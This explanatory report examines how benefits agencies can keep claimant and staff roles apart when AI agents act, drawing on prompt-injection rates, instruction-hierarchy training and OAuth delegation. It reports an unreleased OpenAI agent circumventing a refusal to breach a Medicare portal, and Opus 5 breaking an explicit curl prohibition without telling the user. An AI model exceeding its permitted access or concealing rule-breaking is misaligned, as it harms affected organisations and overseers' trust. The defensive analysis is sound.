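| 10 November | The government accepts all recommendations of a rapid review |
| 23 November | Gallagher tables the papers |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July. It waited about a month before telling Services Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it should have informed those affected much sooner.

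The Australian side also lost time. Staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend passed before they began to test the claim. Albanese's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Albanese complained that OpenAI had written only to a public mailbox. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports that he criticized the company's response.

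News reports differ on the day of the breach. TechRadar and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) give 18 June, while the timeline from the tabled papers gives 19 June. Time zones probably explain the difference. When it was 4am on 19 June in Canberra, it was 6pm on 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time, which computer logs often use, and 11am on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

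The same difference adds a day to the delay that TechRadar reports. Its count of 84 days runs from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. The email went out on the morning of 9 September in San Francisco, and the interval was 83 days on either country's calendar.

The breach has changed Australian policy more than its direct damage would suggest. The government plans to require AI companies to report such incidents and to set up an AI regulator, with legislation due in parliament in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until then, companies decide whether to report them.

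It is less clear whether anyone broke the law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. But according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's version of a news report, the agent broke no current law, and federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

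### A software flaw, not a confusion of roles

The Medicare breach was elevation in the broad sense, because an outsider's request ran with permissions that the outsider lacked. But it is not a real example of what could happen to Rosa's debt, because no official or program mistook the agent for a member of staff, and the agent did not need to claim to be one. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that a language model on the government's side read a request and complied with it.

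The portal let anyone ask for statistics, and a flaw allowed the server to run a visitor's input as instructions. That resembles SQL injection, although OpenAI's email does not identify the exact type of flaw. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and programmers know how to repair flaws of this general kind.

Services Australia therefore needed to repair the server. The agent needed no account, so a better list of what claimants and caseworkers may do would not have stopped it. Repairing every flaw of this type would not, however, protect Rosa's agency from Daniel's assistant, because in that example all the software works as its developers intended and the debt is still cancelled without a decision.

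The agent's conduct is more relevant to Rosa than the flaw. OpenAI had given it a harmless research task, and when it met a refusal, it looked for a way round it. Rosa's agent would be doing the same if it met a broken waiver form and found a hidden command instead. But the Medicare agent was an unreleased model under evaluation, without the usual safeguards, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the agents that claimants can buy.

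### No citizen's agent obtained an agency decision

No citizen's agent obtained a decision reserved for a public agency in any of these four cases. The gym assistant served a customer of a private business. The Medicare agent reached a government server, but it did not represent a claimant or change anyone's entitlement. The demonstrations on Atlassian's products exposed internal data but did not involve a decision by an official.

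A case of that kind could also be hard to recognise, because the records would show a waiver by Daniel, and Rosa would have little reason to complain about the news she had hoped for. The two live incidents were discovered in other ways. OpenAI found one by searching its own records, and the gym assistant's actions became a news story.

There are also still few opportunities for such a case to occur. The American and British public assistants only give information, so a citizen can't talk them into granting anything. But a citizen's own agent can already fill in government forms, and a caseworker's assistant can read what people submit.

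### What demonstrations can show about frequency

Cato's work shows that an outsider's ticket can make a model use an engineer's permissions. One success is enough to establish that, so it doesn't matter that Cato sells products for controlling such tools. The same reasoning applies to the findings of PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors its customers' AI suppliers.

How often such attacks succeed is another matter. Suppose an assistant reads $n$ documents a year. Let $a$ be the share that contain text calling for an action their author may not take, $s$ the share of those on which the assistant acts, and $c$ the share of these actions that no later check stops. The expected number of unauthorised actions is then:

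$$N = n \times a \times s \times c$$

A successful demonstration shows that $s$ and $c$ were above zero for one product, with one configuration, at one time. It gives no estimate of $a$, because the researchers wrote the malicious text themselves. Estimating $s$ would require the number of attempts they made, which neither company's account gives. Researchers also have much more reason to publish attacks that work than attacks that fail.

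The value of $a$ may differ greatly between a company's support desk and a benefits office. Suppose two organisations each read 100,000 documents a year, have no later checks, and use assistants that wrongly act on one in 10,000 texts that ask for an unauthorised action. At the support desk, one ticket in 1,000 contains such an order, so there are 100 orders a year and about one unauthorised action every hundred years. At the benefits office, every document is an honest request for a waiver, so the expected number of unauthorised waivers is ten a year. The comparison probably overstates the office's problem, since an honest request is less likely to mislead a model than text written for that purpose. But it shows why an agency can't assume it will have as few unauthorised actions as a company whose customers rarely ask for things they aren't entitled to.

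Waizel and colleagues also report that a web search found many service portals that attackers could target. The search does not show how many of the organisations running them had connected a model to their tickets, or how many had suffered an attack.

Live incidents don't give a rate either. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its misaligned agents, a large number for one company. But OpenAI found those incidents in its own review, and the count doesn't separate government services from other targets or include agents that citizens run themselves. Low counts elsewhere are not very reassuring, because Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

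## Can the model itself keep citizen and staff roles apart?

Rosa's problem began when a language model acted on a sentence that it should only have reported. A model that knew who may ask for what, and refused everything else, would prevent this. The best models of 2026 resist almost every individual attempt to plant an instruction in the text they read. But attackers can try repeatedly, and in customer service tests models often skip steps that the rules require. So an agency can use the model to reduce mistakes, but shouldn't make it the only safeguard keeping Rosa's role separate from Daniel's.

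### How a model learns who is asking

An assistant's developer gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation starts. For the agency's public assistant, the prompt might state that the user is a claimant, that claimants may change their address or request a waiver, and that only caseworkers may grant waivers. The agency's software should fill in the user's role from the sign-in record, not from the chat.

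The software also labels every later piece of text by where it came from. Rosa's messages are labeled "user", while a letter or web page that the agent opens is labeled "tool". *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model gives more weight to text that has a trusted label, so a labeling mistake undermines everything else. If Daniel's assistant pasted Rosa's letter into Daniel's own message, the model would read her words as his.

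### Ranking the instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed training models to rank the sources of their instructions and follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. It compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. Operating systems had long since introduced levels of privilege, and the paper proposed similar levels for models, with the system message first, then the user, then text from tools. OpenAI later added a level for the developer between the system message and the user.

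Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable responses. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be those that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting from the top. Then:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agency's instructions forbid the public assistant to grant waivers. This rules out every response that grants one. If Rosa asks for an answer in Polish, the model chooses among the remaining responses that are in Polish. If she asks it to cancel her debt, the model disregards the request because none of the remaining responses does that.

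The rule ranks positions in a conversation, not people. Rosa is the user of the public assistant and Daniel is the user of his, so it ranks them equally. Any difference between a claimant and a caseworker has to come from the agency's instructions, and the ranking only makes the model more likely to follow them.

The rule also applies only when instructions conflict. Suppose Daniel tells his assistant to sort out Rosa's case, and the agency's instructions don't cover waivers. Granting the waiver Rosa requests in her letter conflicts with nothing ranked above the letter, so a model that read the rule literally would grant it. The agency can prevent this by forbidding the assistant to grant waivers, but it has to think of every action it needs to forbid in advance.

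An agency may also need more levels than OpenAI's four, because it might rank its own rules first, followed by instructions from supervisors, caseworkers, claimants and documents, in that order. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method for five levels and reports that no published method had gone beyond three or four.

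*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) reports that existing training data also lacks conflicts between two goals, which current models handle poorly. The data covers only conflicts that involve a constraint, such as a forbidden word. Rosa's case looks like a conflict between goals, because Daniel wants a summary and the letter calls for a waiver. The study generated 9,544 examples of goal conflicts and used them to train two small models.

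### What the training achieves

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and a program rewards the good ones. Each exercise contained a simple high-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model, without safety guardrails, tested messages that conflicted with the rule on GPT-5-Mini, revised them and kept the last version for the exercise. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward if its response still obeyed the rule. Some exercises contained requests that only resembled forbidden ones, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

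Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When users contradicted the developer, as Rosa would if she asked the public assistant for a waiver, the score rose from 83% to 95%. When the developer contradicted the system message, the score stayed at 86%. The training also helped against attacks unlike the exercises. On OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, some of which tried to make an agent send malicious emails, the score rose from 44% to 100%.

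A fixed set of attacks is an easy test, however, because nobody adapts to the defence. Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts, with bounties for success. The attackers broke 36.2% of tasks with the original model, after an average of 33 attempts per task, and 11.7% with the trained one, after an average of 52. They broke 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked each response. OpenAI also trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, and the attacking model's success rate rose gradually during training.

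The improvement came with a drop from 0.46 to 0.40 in a score meant to reflect what users like. A version trained without the exercises on permitted requests scored 83.1% instead of 95.0% on avoiding needless refusals, and 61.3% instead of 77.3% on helpfulness. A model trained that way might refuse even to file Rosa's waiver request because it had learned to avoid waivers.

### Tests of job roles and service rules

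The permissions of a public office are much more complex than a secret PIN. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark by Sanyal and colleagues, uses invented organisations with hierarchies and permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled on this benchmark when several access rules interacted. That result is out of date, but agencies do have such rules. For example, Daniel might be allowed to grant waivers only up to a certain amount, and never to a relative.

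The best-known tests of service agents are the tau-bench family, which began in 2024. An agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow a written policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in the second version, some tools only read records while others change them, and some tasks require the agent to refuse. The score depends on the final state of the database and on whether a few statements about the run are true.

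An agent can leave the database correct and still break a rule, for example by changing the right address without first checking who was asking. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) therefore relabelled runs from the third version, which has 164 airline and retail tasks. It found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its labels agreed with a human's on 27 of 30 runs. Both models are small and open, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models.

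*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks tau-bench runs for violations, some of which concern roles. These include opening an account based on a name alone, exposing another customer's details and accepting a false claim of authority.

Even if an agent follows an identity check perfectly, someone else who knows the answers can pass it, just as they could use a stolen password. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests a voice agent for an invented bank. Callers must give the last four digits of a card, their name, and their address or phone number, and Rosa's sister or her AI agent could supply all of these.

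*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to Rosa's situation. It tested seven models on 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including government benefits, and scored the result separately from the steps that led to it, such as giving notices, obtaining consent and checking a person's authority to act.

| | Runs | Right result | Right result and all required steps |
|---|---|---|---|
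| Government benefits | 140 | 118 (84.3%) | 6 (4.3%) |
| All six fields | 840 | 582 (69.3%) | 116 (13.8%) |

A single missed step fails the whole run, and many of the steps are notices to the customer, so the 4.3% doesn't measure how often agents respected their roles. But one failure that Yu and colleagues describe does concern roles. An agent correctly submitted an insurance claim for review but never checked that the person reporting it had authority to do so. A benefits agency would face the same problem if Rosa's sister called about the debt.

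The grading is imperfect too. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the steps that fixed rules couldn't check. Its verdicts matched an expert's on 106 of 120 runs, but the developers had used those same runs to refine it. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the translation of the regulations into rules. The scores are also already somewhat dated, because OpenAI has since replaced its best-scoring model in the test, GPT-5.4, several times.

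In the main test, agents could only prepare a draft, and the software submitted it once the customer had confirmed it. Yu and colleagues also report results for GPT-5.4 when it could submit directly. Fully correct runs fell from 25 of 120 to 1, mostly because the grader penalised any direct submission. With all the checks on submission removed, the number was 22. These results are weak evidence about whether a model can be trusted with the final step. The paper also states that both results come from the same recorded runs, which is hard to reconcile with their different shares of right results.

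### How often does prompt injection still work?

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instruction is in material that the agent reads. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the benchmark results from the system card for Claude Opus 5. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report newer results from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. In both sets of results, the attacker gets 15 attempts.

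| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Tracker, late 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Tracker, late 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Tracker, late 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Tracker, late 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | System card, July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | System card, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | System card, July 2026 |

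The attacks in the two sets may differ, so small gaps between them mean little. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have successors now. The large gap between the best and worst models matters more to an agency, because the agency can choose the model behind Daniel's assistant but not the one behind Rosa's agent.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that an agent is more at risk from instructions in the letters it reads than from those typed in chat. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave way to about 0.05% of individual attempts at direct attack, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, but to 3.77% of indirect attempts, in which the instructions are in material the model reads. For its successor, GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures equivalent to 0.01%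 and 2.87%, but it appeared on a minor news site and doesn't give the number of attempts.

The most encouraging result is for agents that use a web browser. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the attack success rate without safeguards is 3.7%, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software, which adds safeguards. In its browser tests of the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic allowed an attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is excellent, but if the scenarios are a fair sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

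### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model resists 99.5% of attacks and attempts are independent, someone who tries 200 times has a $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula usually overstates the danger because real attempts are not independent. The next table compares its predictions with measured rates for four earlier Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the other two from the benchmark that Schneier quotes. Newer models have replaced all four, but the pattern is still useful.

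| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to attack while in others every attempt fails, so later attempts mostly fail in the same scenarios as earlier ones. The measured risk still rises a great deal with the number of attempts. An agency can learn little from a single-attempt rate unless it also knows how often people can try.

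An agency can't block a claimant's letters the way a sign-in page locks an account after several wrong passwords, because claimants may write as often as they need to and each letter looks different. Attempts to plant instructions can also come from many people. If 1,000 claimants each sent a letter with a planted instruction, and each letter had a 0.2% chance of working, the agency should expect about two unauthorised waivers.

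### How much to leave to the model

The best argument for relying on the model is that it can respond to situations the rules don't cover. Suppose Rosa mentions in her letter that she moved to escape a violent partner, who still knows her password. A list of permissions would let anyone signed in as Rosa see her new address. A good model could flag the danger to Daniel before the address appeared on her account. Training also prevents many ordinary mistakes, such as treating an honest request for a waiver as an order.

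*LLMAC* (2026) takes this argument further by proposing a language model as the single layer that decides who gets access to what. The model could combine several kinds of access rule, weigh the circumstances and explain each decision. These explanations would help both Rosa and Daniel, but a model can also produce a plausible explanation for breaking a rule.

Opus 5 did this during Anthropic's internal use, with no attacker involved. Its instructions prohibited using curl, a program for fetching web pages, when its usual tools couldn't open a page. In its reasoning, the model called the instruction "unambiguous", but then argued that this reading would make the restriction absurd and fetched the page with curl. It didn't tell the user it had broken the rule. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. But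 a benefits assistant would often handle cases that could prompt this kind of reasoning, because a strict reading of the waiver rules can leave a family without rent money.

Better training will probably lower these rates further, but nobody has shown that it can bring them to zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An agency would also have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model or the system prompt, because a result for one combination may not hold for another.

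The agency has more control over what the model can access. Attackers broke Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when it operated a computer, but all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat. If Daniel's assistant has no tool for granting waivers, or if software outside the model checks every call, a planted instruction can't cancel the debt directly. It could still distort the summary, and Daniel might then grant a waiver he would have refused after reading the letter himself.

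## How should a person pass limited authority to an agent?

Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, spent months trying to recover taxes that the District of Columbia had wrongly withheld from her. Then she gave the task to an AI agent. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill to verify where she lived, uploaded the bill and followed up by phone. Gleason described this at an event in Washington on 5 November 2026, and MeriTalk reports that she could not yet say whether the refund would arrive.

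She also warned that an agent with a person's login can get the same access as that person, even if the person wants it to do only a few things. Gleason asked how people could limit an agent's authority, withdraw it later and keep track of which tools they had authorised.

If Rosa gives her password to the agent on her phone, it could also close her claim or redirect her rent money to another bank account. The agency can instead issue the agent its own access token, which covers only the actions Rosa has agreed to.

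### Why people share passwords anyway

A password shared with an agent works immediately on almost any website. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that giving credentials to agents has quickly become common.

When Rosa shares her password with her agent, the agency's records also show every change as hers, so neither she nor the agency can later prove which changes the agent made. To end the agent's access, she has to change her password, which also cuts off anyone else she has shared it with, such as her sister.

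A company can require its employees' agents to use their own credentials, but a public agency would struggle to enforce such a rule on the agents that claimants choose. NIST mentions early work by the standards body FIDO on credentials that would belong to an agent but be tied to its user. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the "secure path" is also the easy one. If an agency forbids sharing without offering another way to connect an agent, more people will probably use agents secretly.

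Agents can also ask for a password in the middle of a task. The Model Context Protocol has a feature that lets an agent ask its user for more information. The protocol warns developers against using this feature for sensitive information, because an agent that gets Rosa's password this way can act as Rosa from then on.

### From Rosa's consent to the agency's check

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Once the traveller authorises the calendar, it can keep reading the itinerary while she is offline.

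To offer this to Rosa, the agency would run an authorisation server, software that records people's consent and issues tokens. The process would take six steps.

1. Rosa's agent identifies itself to the authorisation server and asks for permission to change her address and request a waiver.
2. The server sends Rosa to the agency's own sign-in page, so she doesn't need to give the agent her password.
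3. A consent page names the agent and lists the two actions, the case and the date when the permission ends. Rosa agrees.
4. The server records her consent and issues an access token to the agent.
5. The agent sends the waiver request to the debt system with the token attached.
6. The debt system checks that the token is genuine, current and intended for this system, and that it covers this action on this case. It then files the request for Daniel to decide.

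The process protects Rosa only if she carries out the second and third steps herself. An agent that controls her browser might read the password as she types it, or press the "agree" button for her. The agency could ask for confirmation on her phone instead, but because her agent runs there, the confirmation would need something the agent can't supply, such as her fingerprint.

### How detailed can the permission be?

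OAuth's original way to limit a token is a list of short labels called scopes. The agency might define one scope for changing an address and another for requesting a waiver. Scopes are simple to check, but they don't identify a particular debt or new address.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), explain that a label is enough to request read access to someone's profile, but not to request a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard adds a structured list in which a program can specify the action, the kind of data, the individual record and details such as an amount. The authorisation server uses this list to ask the user for consent, and it must refuse a list that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise.

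Designers have to write these lists carefully, because the values within one entry multiply. Suppose an entry contains the actions "create" and "change" and the data types "address" and "waiver". It then requests every combination:

$$\{\text{create}, \text{change}\} \times \{\text{address}, \text{waiver}\}$$

That makes four permissions, including "change waiver". If the agency's software uses that command to record a decision on a waiver, the entry is a request for Daniel's power to forgive the debt, even though each word in it looks harmless. Listing "change address" and "create waiver request" as separate entries avoids the problem.

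The agent can also ask for a token that is narrower than Rosa's consent. She has agreed to both the waiver request and the address change, but the agent can request the waiver with a token that covers only that action. Her consent to the address change remains in place, and if the waiver token leaks, whoever finds it can't use it to redirect her letters.

### A token that names Rosa and her agent

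The token for the waiver request could contain the following fields, given here in plain words instead of code.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The agency's authorisation server |
| Person represented | Rosa |
| Acting agent | The agent on Rosa's phone |
| Registered software | The product that Rosa's agent runs on |
| Where it works | The waiver request service only |
| Permitted action | Submit a waiver request |
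| Record | Rosa's overpayment, by case number |
| Valid | From 10:00 to 10:30 today |
| Token number | A unique reference for logs and cancellation |

The agency's systems should refuse any action that a token doesn't list, so the agent's token needs no field that forbids granting a waiver. The authorisation server should list "grant a waiver" only in tokens for authorised staff. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on digital identity, Bucci and Lu recommend refusing unlisted actions by default. They would do so even during a network failure, when a system can't complete its checks.

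The token names Rosa and her agent separately. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this delegation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). If the token named only Rosa, they would call it impersonation, because any service that received it would treat the agent as Rosa. Impersonation can still be much safer than a shared password, since the token may cover a single action or expire within minutes. But the agency's log would again record everything the agent did under Rosa's name.

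If the agency knows it is dealing with an agent, it can set stricter limits for the agent than for Rosa. It can also block a faulty product without locking that product's customers out of their accounts. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) want agents to act as delegates of their users instead of impersonating them. They would require each agent to prove what its user has authorised and to remain distinguishable from the user.

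Under RFC 8693, the authorisation server's operator decides whether a token names both the person and the agent. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards don't define a consistent way to describe delegated agents, and proposes separate fields for the authorising person, the acting agent and the registered software, as in the table above. The agent and the software need separate fields because thousands of people may run agents on the same product. The proposal is an individual draft from April 2026 with an expiry date of 29 October, so an agency can't assume that other organisations' software will support it.

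### The intersection rule

Rosa can't give her agent a power that she lacks herself, and the agency may not want software to do everything that Rosa may do. The agent's effective authority $E$ should therefore contain only the actions that pass three limits:

$$E = P \cap C \cap G$$

Here $P$ is the set of actions that Rosa's own permissions allow. The ceiling $C$ is the most that the agency lets this kind of agent do for anybody, and $G$ is what Rosa has granted for the present task. The intersection symbol $\cap$ keeps only the actions that the sets share.

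The next table applies the rule to five actions. It compares the two-action grant Rosa intended with what would happen if she carelessly ticked a box marked "everything".

| Action | Rosa's permissions | Agent's ceiling | Result with her two-action grant | Result if she ticks "everything" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a waiver | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| File an appeal | Yes | Yes | Refused | Allowed |
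| Close her claim | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |
| Read Tomasz's file | No | Yes, reading files in general | Refused | Refused |
| Grant a waiver | No | No | Refused | Refused |

If Rosa ticks the wrong box, she loses some control over her own case, because the agent could file an appeal she doesn't want. But the mistake doesn't expose Tomasz's file or cancel her debt. The rule would also block the badly written entry that included "change waiver", provided the debt system checks Rosa's permissions as well as the token.

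All three limits can change after the server issues a token. Rosa's claim might end, or the agency might lower the ceiling for a product after discovering a fault. Bucci and Lu therefore recommend checking authority when the action takes place.

The task's grant matters most for Daniel's assistant because his staff role already allows him to approve waivers. If he asks for a summary of Rosa's case, $G$ should contain only permission to read the file. A sentence in her letter could still mislead the model into trying to approve a waiver, but the debt system would refuse it.

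### When an agent passes work to another agent

Suppose Rosa's agent hands the waiver request to a second agent that specialises in benefit forms. If $E_1$ is the first agent's effective authority, the second agent's is:

$$E_2 = E_1 \cap C_2 \cap G_2$$

The second agent is limited by its own ceiling, its own task, and everything that limited the first agent. Its authority is the intersection of these limits, so authority can only stay the same or shrink along the chain. Bucci and Lu call this narrowing attenuation. In this example, the second agent would receive permission to submit the request but no permission for the address.

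Taking the intersection also stops a public assistant from getting a staff agent to do what the assistant can't do itself. The staff agent's ceiling may include granting waivers, but Rosa's request doesn't carry that authority, so the intersection excludes it. To grant the waiver, the staff agent would need separate authority from somebody entitled to give it.

RFC 8693 defines a way to carry these limits from one program to the next. When Rosa signs in to the agency's public assistant, the assistant can send the authorisation server one token that identifies Rosa and another that identifies itself. The server checks both and returns a new token for the particular system the assistant needs to call. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute. The assistant therefore does not need a service account that can change every case. The server should also authenticate the program that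 requests the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who has stolen one token could trade it for others.

The standard doesn't apply the intersection rule by itself. A token can list the agents a request has passed through, but that list doesn't limit what the latest agent may do. The operator of the authorisation server decides which permissions go into each new token, so the agency has to program the server to calculate the intersection. NIST also points to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to narrow authority at each handover.

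An intersection is harder to calculate when two organisations use different names for their permissions. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data and includes a description of its limits in ordinary language. The accounting agent replies with an exact version, such as read-only access to two columns of one table, and the user or the first agent approves it. The exact version leaves a record that people can check later, but the accounting agent might misunderstand or ignore the limits. South and colleagues accept that the party enforcing such limits can become a critical point of failure. A benefits agency should therefore let outside agents describe their limits but enforce them with its own software.

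### Ending the agent's authority

Rosa's consent may need to last for weeks, until the agency answers, but each token can expire much sooner because the authorisation server can keep issuing new ones while her consent stands. Jones and colleagues give an example of a token that lasts 1,800 seconds, or thirty minutes.

Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, so short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft. NIST also recommends methods that make the sender prove it is the program to which the server issued the token, so that a thief can't use a copy. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

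If Rosa withdraws her consent, the server immediately stops issuing tokens. A token the agent already has may still work until it expires, unless the debt system checks it with the server at every call. With thirty-minute tokens, the agent could keep its access for up to thirty minutes. If it always has a current token and Rosa withdraws at a random moment, it would keep access for fifteen minutes on average.

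Token exchange can make the delay longer. The standard doesn't link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the first doesn't normally cancel the second. Let $L$ be the lifetime of each token and $n$ the number of exchanges after Rosa withdraws her consent. If the server never rechecks her consent and each exchange happens just before the old token expires, access can continue for:

$$D_{\max} = (n + 1)L$$

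If each token lasts thirty minutes, exchanging tokens twice could extend access to up to an hour and a half. The agency can prevent this by ensuring that no new token expires later than the one it replaces, and by checking Rosa's consent at every exchange.

Rosa may also withdraw her consent while her agent is acting. Bucci and Lu regard this timing conflict as unavoidable, so the agency needs a rule on whether to complete actions already under way. It can safely complete a waiver request, because Rosa can withdraw the request before Daniel decides. It has more reason to stop a change of bank details just before a payment.

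All this assumes that Rosa remembers which agents she has authorised. To answer Gleason's question about keeping track, the agency could list them on Rosa's account page, with each one's permissions and latest actions, and a button to remove it.

### Credentials that describe the delegation

South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person and that this person has authorised the action. They propose three linked tokens:

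- A user token identifies the person and works like those that websites already use for sign-in.
- An agent token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and known limitations.
- A delegation token refers to the other two and contains the permissions, the expiry conditions and, if the user wishes, a summary of the task.

The user first registers the agent with an identity provider, the organisation that confirms who people are when they sign in. The delegation token carries the user's own digital signature, which a service could check itself. In the ordinary OAuth process, the service relies on the authorisation server to confirm that the user agreed. The signature would give the agency better evidence if the user later denied having authorised the agent.

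The description of the agent's limitations can prevent mistakes unrelated to permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with her ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent the complete records, including a video assessment it can't process, and the agent produces a diagnosis without the video. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the recording. Rosa's agent might similarly be unable to read the agency's scanned letters.

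South and colleagues also discuss how users should express the limits. Rosa might write "deal with my debt, but don't agree to a repayment plan". A language model would turn this into exact rules, and Rosa would review them before they took effect. Ordinary software could then enforce the rules even if somebody tricked the agent. But Rosa may overlook a mistake in them, especially if the list is long, and a planted instruction could influence the model that writes the rules. South and colleagues leave tests of how reliably models write such rules to future work.

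They advise basing enforcement on resources, meaning the data and tools an agent may use, because software can list resources more easily than open-ended tasks. This suits much of Rosa's case, such as keeping her agent out of Tomasz's file. It is not enough if a waiver request and the decision on it are two entries in the same record, since her agent must write the request and never the decision. The agency would then also have to specify the permitted action, which it can do because its own software, unlike the open web, offers a limited number of actions.

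One drawback of the scheme is that users may have to sign in separately to authorise an agent at each service. Another is that the identity provider can see which services a person's agents use. If the government is the provider, it could learn a lot about someone's dealings with different agencies. South and colleagues consider an alternative in which people carry signed credentials and show a service only the facts it needs. This offers more privacy, but the software for renewing and cancelling such credentials is less mature.

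### NIST's project on agent identity

In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards can work together for agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth and the Model Context Protocol. The proposal invited comments until 2 April. It asked how to handle authority that an agent exercises on somebody's behalf, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need.

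The proposal covered agents that organisations run themselves. It left public-facing agents and individuals' own agents for possible later work, so the first phase would not have helped an agency deal with Rosa's agent.

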